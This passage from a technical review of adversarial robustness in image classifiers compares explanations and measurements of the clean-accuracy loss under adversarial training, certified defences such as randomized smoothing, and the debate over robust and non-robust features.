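Here C is the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget, averaged over images. Reducing the usual loss also reduces SCORE while the loss is well above C, but can increase SCORE once the loss falls below C. Pang and colleagues suggested this as one explanation of robust overfitting, without calling it conclusive. In their one-dimensional test, SCORE began to rise when the usual loss reached C.

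In practice they kept the usual form of the loss but used the squared error as its measure of difference. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES, this change and a cap on the loss raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.1% to 49.6%. A large network trained with a million generated images reached 88.6% clean accuracy, compared with 86.9% for an earlier network of the same size and almost the same robust accuracy. Some of the large network's gain may come from the smaller TRADES weight they used.

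These gains are useful, but they leave most of the loss in clean accuracy in place. With SCORE, researchers still measure robustness by checking only whether the predicted label is right. Pang and colleagues assumed, as most researchers do, that the right label stays the same within the perturbation budget. They also acknowledged that a trade-off due to limited data would remain.

### Which explanations are compatible

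The theories differ in what would remove the loss of clean accuracy:

| Explanation | Does a classifier exist that is both accurate and robust? | What would remove the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict in the data (Tsipras and colleagues) | No | Only a weaker attacker |
| Limited data (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Yes | More images, with or without labels |
| Simple classifiers (Nakkiran) | Yes, but a more complex one | A richer set of classifiers |
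| Loss function (Pang and colleagues) | Yes, if labels stay the same within the budget | A different training loss |

The last three theories can all be true of the same network, which can be too simple, have too little training data, and be trained with a loss function that pushes its outputs to be too flat. Nakkiran also noted that explanations based on data, computation and complexity may overlap. Wang adds another possible cause, the sensitivity of a network's final layer, which helps the network tell similar classes apart but also exposes it to attack.

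A conflict in the data contradicts the other three theories only if it covers the whole dataset, and it could affect only some images. The attacked CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid may be such cases, because keeping their original labels may conflict with labelling similar clean images correctly. For the other images, there may be an accurate and robust solution that current networks have not learned.

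The explanations based on the loss function and on class separation are harder to reconcile. If classes were so far apart that every image kept its label with certainty under any perturbation within the budget, the true probabilities would not change. C would then be zero, and the usual loss would have no built-in conflict with accuracy. Pang and colleagues' explanation therefore requires that perturbations make some images more ambiguous, even if their most likely label stays the same.

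For CIFAR-10, the limited-data explanation has the most direct support. Adversarially trained networks fit clean and attacked training images almost equally well, and extra unlabelled images recovered about half of the lost clean accuracy. Neither result shows that enough data would recover the rest. This explanation is compatible with the weaker claim of Tsipras and colleagues, that standard networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features. A network that cannot use those features must learn others from the same number of images, and those may take more examples to learn.

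## Measurements of the clean accuracy lost, method by method

Papers on defences usually give a robust network's clean accuracy but not the accuracy of the same network after standard training, so readers cannot tell how much the defence cost. *VanillaBench*, a benchmark from July 2026, makes this comparison for all 186 defended networks on four of RobustBench's leaderboards. It uses several reference points:

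- The best entry, the median entry and the median of the ten best entries in public rankings of image classifiers, with and without classifiers that used extra training data.
- The best classifier published up to the same year as the robust network.
- A network of the same design with standard training.

The table gives the average loss of clean accuracy in percentage points. The last column covers only the networks whose exact design has a published standard accuracy.

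| Leaderboard | Networks | Against the best classifier | Against the median | Against a matched design | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

Comparing robust and standard networks of the same design comes closest to isolating the effect of adversarial training, because the best classifiers in the rankings often have newer designs. A few robust networks have higher clean accuracy than their standard counterparts, but by no more than 0.4 points.

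The main weakness is that 94 of the 184 matches are stand-ins. For example, a 70-layer network that appears often on the leaderboards has no published standard accuracy, so *VanillaBench* uses a 40-layer network half as wide. On CIFAR-100, it seems to have used the stand-in's CIFAR-10 accuracy by mistake. It lists the leading network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its stand-in, which implies a standard accuracy of 95.34%. The stand-in has that accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a similar network with standard training reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. The average loss of 17.5 points is therefore probably too high, and the 14.0 points from the ten exact matches is a safer estimate.

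Other choices make the loss look smaller than it is. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks used extra training data, but the standard networks matched with them generally did not. On ImageNet every match is exact, but the standard accuracies come from an older training recipe, and better ones exist.

The loss has shrunk since 2019. On ImageNet, robust networks from 2019 averaged 62.6% clean accuracy, 25.0 points below the best classifier at the time. Those from 2024 averaged 77.4%, 13.7 points below the best classifier at that time. On CIFAR-10, the average fell from 87.0% in 2019 to 84.6% in 2020, then rose to 93.2% in 2023 and slipped to 91.4% in 2024.

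Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, measured the loss of clean accuracy without stand-ins. They started with a transformer of 85 million parameters that had received standard training, and trained it further on PGD examples at 8/255. The third dataset, Tiny ImageNet, has small photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | AutoAttack after |
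|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 85.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 64.1% | 22.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 80.9% | 58.8% | 14.9% |

Clean accuracy falls by about 11 points with ten classes and 22 with 100 or 200, the same pattern as in *VanillaBench*. With more classes, more images probably lie close to a boundary with another class.

### The trade-off as a curve

On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the ten most robust networks average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98 networks. Larger networks and extra images raise both robust and clean accuracy, so the trade-off between them doesn't show in a comparison across the leaderboard. It appears when only the training changes and the network and data stay fixed.

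Zhang and colleagues measured the loss of clean accuracy under TRADES by varying the weight the method puts on the difference between a network's outputs for clean and attacked images. They used a small network on CIFAR-10 and tested its robustness with 20-step PGD.

| TRADES weight | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
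| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 82.9% | 50.3% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The first gains in robustness sacrifice less clean accuracy per point than the last ones. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 11.2 points. Raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell by only 0.25 points over the whole range of weights.

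A new method improves the trade-off only if it lies above the curve of clean against robust accuracy produced by varying the TRADES weight, with more clean accuracy at the same robust accuracy or the reverse. If it raises clean accuracy by four percentage points and lowers robust accuracy by three, a smaller TRADES weight might have had the same effect. AutoAttack results are stronger evidence in this comparison than PGD results.

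When Wang and colleagues updated only the 3.6% of parameters that received the largest gradients from attacked images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 41.2% to 41.6%, but clean accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.6%. Switching to MART raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 44.7% and cut clean accuracy to 75.9%. They acknowledged that their method does not eliminate the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy.

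### A separate budget for each image

Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argued that a single budget is too large for some training images and too small for others. A picture of a bird may be so close to a picture of a deer that no classifier should give the same label to everything within 8/255 of it. Another picture may stay recognisable under much larger changes. Their method gives each image its own budget:

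1. Train with one budget for all images at first, usually for ten passes through CIFAR-10. A new network gets so many images wrong that the separate budgets would otherwise shrink at once.
2. After that, attack each image with a budget slightly larger than its last one. If the network still classifies it correctly, move towards the larger budget.
3. If not, try the old budget, and keep it if the network withstands the attack.
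4. If that attack succeeds too, move towards a slightly smaller budget.
5. Train on an attack with the chosen budget, but use the clean image if the network already misclassifies it.

The images that ended up with small budgets were often ambiguous to people too. Balaji and colleagues' networks lay above the curve for ordinary adversarial training at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. The table shows accuracy with one budget for all images and with separate budgets, tested with 1,000 steps of PGD at 8/255.

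| Dataset and network | Clean, one budget | Clean, separate budgets | Robust, one budget | Robust, separate budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 86.9% | 91.3% | 44.8% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 59.6% | 68.8% | 25.5% | 24.4% |

The large CIFAR-10 network seems to have gained both clean accuracy and accuracy under white-box attack. But its accuracy on adversarial examples transferred from a separately trained copy fell from 62.8% to 58.2%, so part of the white-box gain may come from gradients that are less useful to an attacker. The ImageNet results look more like a tradeoff. Separate budgets raised a 50-layer network's clean accuracy from 51.0% to 62.7%, and its accuracy under a weak attack of 4/255 from 50.9% to 61.5%. But at 16/255, the budget used to train the original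 network, accuracy fell from 35.8% to 22.7%.

Balaji and colleagues did not report results on AutoAttack, which came out a year later, but similar methods have done badly on it. *Robust Alignment* lists 85.5% clean accuracy and 37.2% under AutoAttack for MMA training, which also adapts the budget to each image. Ordinary adversarial training with weight averaging has 83.5% and 49.9%, so MMA's clean accuracy is two points higher and its accuracy under AutoAttack is almost thirteen points lower. Customized adversarial training, which adjusts both the budget and the label of each image, had 73.4% accuracy under PGD but only 34.8% under AutoAttack.

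*PUMA* (2024), which proposes a way to remove unhelpful training images, also tests different attack budgets for different images on a small network trained with a million generated images. Smaller budgets for some images raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. The paper attributes this to a weaker attack on average, which any smaller budget would produce.

### Gentler attacks and helper examples

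*Friendly adversarial training* limits how far the training attack goes. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) points out that a full-strength attack can push a training image deep into the region of another class. Attacked images of different classes then mix inside the network, which has difficulty fitting them. The method therefore stops PGD a fixed number of steps, between zero and three, after the network first misclassifies the image. If the network never misclassifies it, the attack runs all its steps. As the network improves, the attack needs more steps to fool it, so training automatically becomes harder.

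Like the TRADES weight, the number of extra steps controls the tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. Taking no extra steps gives the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robustness. Beyond about two, clean accuracy continues to fall but robustness hardly rises. The table compares friendly training with published figures for the original methods. The last column shows accuracy under 20-step PGD.

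| Method | Training budget | Clean accuracy | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Friendly training | 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Friendly training | 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 0.031 | 84.9% | 56.6% |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% |

Friendly training also works with larger perturbation budgets than ordinary adversarial training, which breaks down on CIFAR-10 when the training budget exceeds about 0.06 (15/255).

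The gain over Mądry and colleagues' network is less impressive than it looks, because early stopping and a higher weight decay also improve their method. Pang and colleagues also found that stopping attacks early reduces robustness more under AutoAttack than under PGD.

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, proposed a different explanation in 2021. They found that adversarial training pushes the class boundary much further away than necessary in some directions, and that this lowers clean accuracy. Their method adds "helper" examples that limit how far the boundary can move. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) gives the loss, which is the TRADES loss plus the term

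γ · L( f(x + 2(x′ − x)), label that a standard network gives to x′ )

Here x′ is the attacked image and γ sets the weight of the new term. The helper example lies in the same direction as the attack but twice as far from the clean image. A network with standard training usually mislabels x′, so the helper example gets the wrong label. The robust network learns to keep the original label up to the budget and to change it beyond that.

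Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli reported a notable gain in clean accuracy from helper examples without a loss of robustness. Later comparisons are less favourable. On CIFAR-100 with a small network, *Robust Alignment* lists 59.2% clean accuracy and 23.8% under AutoAttack for helper examples, compared with 55.4% and 24.5% for its own run of TRADES. Gaining 3.8 points of clean accuracy for a loss of 0.7 points of robustness is reasonable, but it may still be a move along the existing trade-off between the two rather than an improvement on it. A comparison on CIFAR-10 found no gain.

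### Learning clean and attacked images separately

That comparison comes from Levi and Kontorovich (2023), in *Splitting the Difference on Adversarial Training*, who suspected that the trade-off arises because clean and attacked images share a label. Their method doubles the number of classes, so that CIFAR-10 has both "cat" and "attacked cat", for example. During training, the attack pushes each image towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and the network learns to label the result as the attacked version of its true class. At test time, the network picks the most probable of the 20 classes, and both "cat" and "attacked cat" are treated as "cat".

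Levi and Kontorovich compared their method with others on the same large type of network, without extra data:

| Method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 85.1% | 54.5% | 51.5% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 55.6% | 53.1% |
| Helper examples | 84.9% | 52.3% | 48.9% |
| Customized budgets and labels | 89.6% | 73.4% | 34.8% |
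| LBGAT | 88.2% | 54.3% | 52.9% |
| Generalist | 91.0% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Separate classes | 95.0% | 54.6% | 40.1% |

With separate classes, the network loses only 0.4 points of clean accuracy. On SVHN it loses none, and its accuracy is 96.9% on clean images and 40.5% under AutoAttack. Levi and Kontorovich said they wanted some robustness for applications that cannot give up clean accuracy, and were not trying to match the most robust networks.

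The robustness of the separate-class network is less certain. Its accuracy is 14.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, while the gap for ordinary adversarial training is only 3 points. Levi and Kontorovich attributed the difference to the attacked classes, which the network learned from PGD examples. If so, the network may partly recognise traces of PGD, much as networks with one-step training learned to recognise FGSM. They tried restarts, a numerically safer version of the final step and attacks on internal features, and found no sign of masked gradients. An attack designed to produce images that look like clean members of a wrong class would be a more direct test.

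Changing this method's weight on the attacked classes trades clean accuracy against robustness. At a weight of 8, clean accuracy was 92.6% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 45.9%. At a weight of 0.1, clean accuracy was 96.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 18.4%. The network trained at 0.1 had higher clean accuracy than one trained in the standard way, so adversarial examples improved its accuracy on ordinary images. Levi and Kontorovich found that TRADES could reach similar clean accuracy only by losing almost all its robustness.

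Two other methods in the table are stronger evidence that training can improve the trade-off. LBGAT trains a standard network alongside the robust one and penalises differences between their class scores. Generalist trains one network on clean images and another on attacked images, and periodically combines their weights into a third network. Generalist has 6.1 points more clean accuracy than TRADES and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack, so the loss of clean accuracy falls from 10.5 points to 4.4. On CIFAR-100, Generalist gained 4.7 points of clean accuracy over TRADES but lost 0.9 under AutoAttack, while LBGAT gained 2.4 points of clean accuracy and 4.4 under AutoAttack. At these levels of robustness, a good part of the usual loss therefore comes from the training method.

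### Adversarial examples that raise clean accuracy

Cihang Xie and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2020) that training on adversarial examples can improve accuracy on clean images. Their method, AdvProp, depends on batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each channel using the average and spread of its values over a batch of images. Attacked images have different averages from clean ones, so a layer that processes both computes statistics that suit neither. AdvProp uses separate normalization layers for clean and attacked images but shares all the other weights. After training, it discards the normalization layers for attacked images.

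On ImageNet, AdvProp raised the clean accuracy of a large network by 0.7 points, to 85.2%, and it helped more on images with noise, blur and similar damage. It was designed to improve accuracy rather than robustness, so it does not escape the trade-off between them. It shows that attacked images contain information useful for classifying clean ones, and that the way a network combines the two kinds of image affects how much clean accuracy is lost.

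Kundu, Pedram and colleagues (2022), in *A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-off*, used the same separation to build one network with an adjustable trade-off. It has two sets of normalization layers and adds noise to its weights when it processes attacked images:

weights used = θ + λ · α · noise

During training, λ is 0 for clean images and 1 for attacked ones, and the network learns the scale α for each layer. Afterwards the user can set λ anywhere between 0 and 1, and lower values give more clean accuracy but less robustness. Kundu and colleagues reported up to 6 points more clean accuracy and 10 points more robust accuracy than an earlier adjustable network. But the user has to choose λ without knowing whether the next image has been attacked.

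### Mixing two classifiers

A mixed classifier runs a standard and a robust network on every image and averages their probabilities. Suppose that the robust network has a weight of 0.6 and the standard one 0.4. If the robust network gives the true class a probability of p, then even a completely fooled standard network cannot change the answer as long as

0.6p > 0.4 + 0.6(1 − p)

which holds when p is above 83%. On a clean image where the robust network is wrong but unsure, the standard network can correct it.

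Mixing a robust network with a standard one works best if the robust network is confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. MixedNUTS, which Yatong Bai and colleagues introduced in 2024, exaggerates that difference by transforming the robust network's class scores with a formula that has three adjustable numbers. Neither network needs further training. MixedNUTS has a clean accuracy of 95.2% on CIFAR-10, which is 4.3 points below the best standard classifier and the smallest gap on the *VanillaBench* leaderboard. Its robust accuracy on RobustBench is just under 70%. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has lower clean accuracy, at 93.7%, but higher robust accuracy, at 73.7%, so mixing has not produced a network that is best on both measures. Mixing also requires running two large networks.

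### A 2026 method that raises both accuracies

*Robust Alignment* first tests which training images contribute to robustness. It defines boundary images as those the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual budget. Attacking these images at that reduced budget, or not at all, barely changed the network's robustness, while weakening the attack on the other images clearly reduced it. This supports Balaji and colleagues' idea that full budgets are wasted on images near a boundary.

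The resulting method, RAAT, uses a small fixed budget for boundary images and adds a term to the loss. The trainer makes two altered copies of an image, for instance by shifting or flipping it, then attacks both and blends the results. The added term trains the network to make its output for this blend match the same blend of its outputs for the unattacked copies. This encourages the output to change gradually as the image changes, instead of staying constant throughout the budget.

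| Dataset and network | Ordinary, clean | RAAT, clean | Ordinary, AutoAttack | RAAT, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 82.9% | 83.7% | 46.7% | 47.9% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 87.5% | 87.5% | 51.0% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100, small | 56.6% | 58.5% | 25.0% | 25.7% |
| CIFAR-100, large | 60.0% | 59.9% | 27.3% | 27.8% |

RAAT improves both clean accuracy and robustness on the small networks, but only robustness on the large ones. The gains are small. A similar small network with standard training has about 94% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so RAAT recovers less than one of the about 11 points lost to adversarial training. A version of RAAT built on a stronger training method reached 51.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, the highest in its comparison. Its clean accuracy was 82.8%, lower than that of four of the eleven rival methods.

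### Randomized smoothing

The loss of clean accuracy also appears in defences that do not train on adversarial examples. One is randomized smoothing, which Carmon and colleagues used to check their gains from extra images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that most later work uses. The method has five steps:

1. Train a network on images with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to every pixel value.
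2. To classify a new image, make about 100 noisy copies and note which class the network chooses most often.
3. Make many more noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count how often the network chooses that class.
4. From the count, calculate a value p that the true probability of this class exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above ½, return the class with a guaranteed radius. Otherwise, give no answer.

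The guarantee is that no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below R can change the most common answer, where

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

A standard Gaussian variable falls below Φ⁻¹(p) with probability p. If σ is 0.25 and p is 99%, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 0.58.

The proof considers how much an attacker can change the vote. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Most of the new cloud overlaps the old one, so the vote cannot change abruptly, whatever the network looks like inside. In the worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates the copies that the network gets right from those it gets wrong. The share of correct votes then falls from p to

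Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 could reduce the share from 99% to 87%, and one of length 0.58 could reduce it to 50%.

More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes the images harder to recognise. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for a 50-layer network on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of test images classified correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown.

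| Noise σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 19% | 12% |

With standard training, the same type of network has about 76% clean accuracy, so the loss is 9 points at the lowest noise level and 32 at the highest. σ controls the trade-off here, as the weight does in TRADES. The zeros come from the limited number of samples. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, p is only about 99.993%, which limits the radius to 3.8σ.

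Smoothing defends against ℓ2 attacks much better than against the ℓ∞ attacks in most defence papers. On ImageNet, changing every pixel value by 4/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1. This exceeds the largest possible radius in the table, so these networks have no guarantee at the leaderboard's usual budget. CIFAR-10 images have fewer pixels, but the guarantee Carmon and colleagues reported for them covers only 2/255, a quarter of the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

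### Certified training with interval bounds

For ℓ∞ attacks, certified training can give a guarantee without random sampling. The simplest form is interval bound propagation, which calculates the range of values that each unit in the network could take under any allowed perturbation. Each pixel value starts with a range from ε below its true value to ε above it. If a layer multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds b, and its inputs have midpoints c and half-widths r, the outputs have

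midpoints Wc + b and half-widths |W| r

where |W| contains the sizes of the weights without their signs. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of a range with zero. If the lowest possible score of the true class in the last layer is still above the highest possible score of every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. The trainer uses these worst-case scores in the loss, so the network learns to make the guarantee hold for as many images as possible.

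The interval method takes little more computation than running the network twice, but its ranges are much too wide. Suppose two units both copy the same input, which lies between −1 and 1, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but the method treats the two values as independent and returns a range from −2 to 2. These errors accumulate from layer to layer. If a unit has 100 inputs with weights of size 0.1, its range is ten times as wide as theirs. A guarantee therefore requires small weights, which limit what the network can learn.

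Training for provable guarantees lowers clean accuracy far more than adversarial training does. RobustBench's documentation names one network with such guarantees on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues trained partly with interval bounds. Its clean accuracy is 44.7%, the lowest of the 98 networks in *VanillaBench*, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.6%. An earlier certified network, which used a different kind of bound, had 27.1% clean accuracy and 23.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD in the TRADES paper's tests. In the same comparison, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had 87.3% clean accuracy and 47.0% under PGD.

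### Why guarantees did not replace adversarial training

Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound, so comparing the two directly favours adversarial training. Loose bounds may explain part of the difference. But certified networks also do worse when both kinds of network are tested under attack. At least at the usual ℓ∞ budget, they lose more clean accuracy than adversarially trained networks and gain less robustness. With smoothing, each certified prediction also takes about 100,000 runs of the network.

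Certified scores have risen since. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model to denoise each copy before an ordinary classifier labelled it. This gave a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with Cohen and colleagues' 49%. The method resembles DiffPure, but the vote over the copies provides a guarantee. Progress against ℓ∞ attacks has been slower. By 2024 the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a little over 40%, while the best adversarially trained network had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

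## Experiments on the features that networks learn

Tsipras and colleagues suggested that standard networks get part of their accuracy from fragile features, which adversarial training removes. If so, a perturbation that makes a network mistake a cat for a dog changes real information about cats and dogs that people cannot see. Alternatively, the perturbation may exploit an error in one particular network that is unrelated to dogs. Several of the same researchers designed experiments to find out which is true.

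### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, defined a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, they measured a feature with two averages over the data:

usefulness = average of y · f(x)

robust usefulness = average of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · f(x + δ) ]

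A feature is useful if the first average is positive, and robust if the second is positive too. Suppose a feature has a usefulness of 0.3, and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5 on any image. Its robust usefulness is −0.2, so under attack it points to the wrong class on average. A feature with a usefulness of 0.8 that an attacker can shift by only 0.2 has a robust usefulness of 0.6.

The ordinary training loss depends only on how useful features are, so a standard network learns both robust and non-robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues claimed that common datasets contain many useful non-robust features and that attacks work by changing them. Nobody can list all the features in a photograph, so they tested the claim by altering the training images.

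### Removing the non-robust features

To make a CIFAR-10 training set with mostly robust features, they took these steps:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x, pick another training image at random as a starting point.
3. Change the starting image over 1,000 gradient steps until it produces nearly the same outputs as x in the network's last intermediate layer.
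4. Give the result the label of x.

The new image has the features that the robust network uses to recognise x. Its other features come mostly from the random starting image, so they carry no information about the label. For comparison, Ilyas and colleagues used a standard network to build a second dataset in the same way. They then used standard training to train new networks on each dataset and tested them on the original test images.

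| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Standard, images built from the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Standard, images built from the standard network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust network's images produced a fairly robust classifier, even though that training included no attacks. Attacks with up to 2,500 steps did not remove its robustness. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the images did not just encode the weights of the network used to build them. Still, the new classifier was much less robust than the adversarially trained one.

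### Learning from images that look mislabelled

The better-known experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to classify ordinary images:

1. Train a standard network.
2. Choose a wrong class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule that shifts every class to the next one on the list. Under the rule, birds become cats and cats become deer.
3. Attack the image with 100 steps of PGD, within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so that the network assigns it to the wrong class.
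4. Save the attacked image with the wrong class as its label.
5. Train a new network on these images in the standard way, and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

People would say that every label in this training set is wrong. The new networks nevertheless did much better than the 10% expected from guessing on CIFAR-10:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
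| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked images, shifted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

With shifted labels, a training image labelled "cat" contains a visible bird and a faint pattern that the first network associates with cats. The new network can learn to connect either one with the label. If it learned from the visible shapes, it will label a normal test photograph of a cat "deer", because the cats in its training set had that label. If it learned the faint patterns, it will label the photograph "cat", provided that normal photographs of cats contain the same pattern. The 43.7% accuracy shows that normal photographs often do contain these patterns. The network gave the label suggested by the visible shape on only 16.2% of the test images.

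Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network, which small perturbations rarely cause to misclassify images. Only 5.8% of the new network's predictions were then correct, and 65.5% followed the visible shapes.

The same idea could explain why adversarial examples transfer. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, a perturbation that changes these features should fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the shifted-label images. After normal training, the types that learned more from these images were also fooled more often by adversarial examples computed on the original network.

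A simple model shows why a classifier might rely heavily on a fragile feature. Suppose one input value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise that has a standard deviation of 1. A second value averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The most accurate classifier divides each average by the variance of the noise, so its weights are 1 and 40. A typical example from the first class scores 5, but lowering its second value by 0.2 reduces the score to −3 and changes the predicted class. Ilyas and colleagues proved that in models of this kind, robust training acts as if every input value had extra noise. With an extra variance of 1, the weights become about 0.5 and 0.1, and no perturbation of length 0.2 changes the predicted class of a typical example.

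### Objections and replies

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to test these findings. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, reported that two initially sceptical commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had independently reproduced the experiment with mislabelled images; the disagreement was about how to interpret the result.

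Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, pointed out that the attack might also add a little robust information. Suppose furriness is a robust feature. With random labels, it starts out unrelated to the label, but an attack towards "cat" makes each image slightly furrier. A new network could learn this faint signal and apply it to real cats. Goh trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only ten provably robust features, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 images. Robust features may therefore explain a good part of the 63.3% in the table. With shifted labels, the same test gave 6.8%, which is worse than guessing, because the robust features still point to the original class. This makes the shifted-label result the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

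Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran's attack pushes one network towards a wrong class while pushing ten other networks towards the right one. The resulting perturbation exploits only what is peculiar to the first network. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the two attacks compare as follows:

| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
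|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct answers after training on the shifted-label images | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Answers that follow the visible shape after the same training | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fool their target almost every time, but other networks learn nothing useful from them. Non-robust features also do not always outweigh visible shapes. In Nakkiran's version of the experiment with ordinary PGD, more answers followed the shapes than the non-robust features, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the opposite with an ℓ2 attack.

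Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile features in the data. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier is robust to any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. A network was also robust after a single pass through the data. But after it was trained until it fitted 99.9% of its 10,000 examples, it misclassified almost every test image when pixels changed by 0.01. To fit the wrong labels, it had to change its prediction sharply between very similar images.

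Wrong labels occur in real datasets too. Sanyal, Dokania and Kanade (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, found some in MNIST and CIFAR and identified them as one cause of vulnerability. Removing them was not enough to make networks robust.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that fixing errors in networks would not remove the vulnerability as long as networks also rely on useful but fragile features. They added that Nakkiran's result strengthens the link between such features and transfer, since other networks also learned nothing from the examples that did not transfer. Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. For every robust feature, one can define a non-robust one that takes the same values on all real data, so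 by this definition every dataset has non-robust features. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh also noted that mixing a robust feature with a useless fragile one produces a "useful non-robust" feature. Engstrom and colleagues accepted that their definition allows this, but argued that such mixtures cannot explain the shifted-label result, because the attack would change only the useless part, and a new network would learn nothing from it that helps on normal images.

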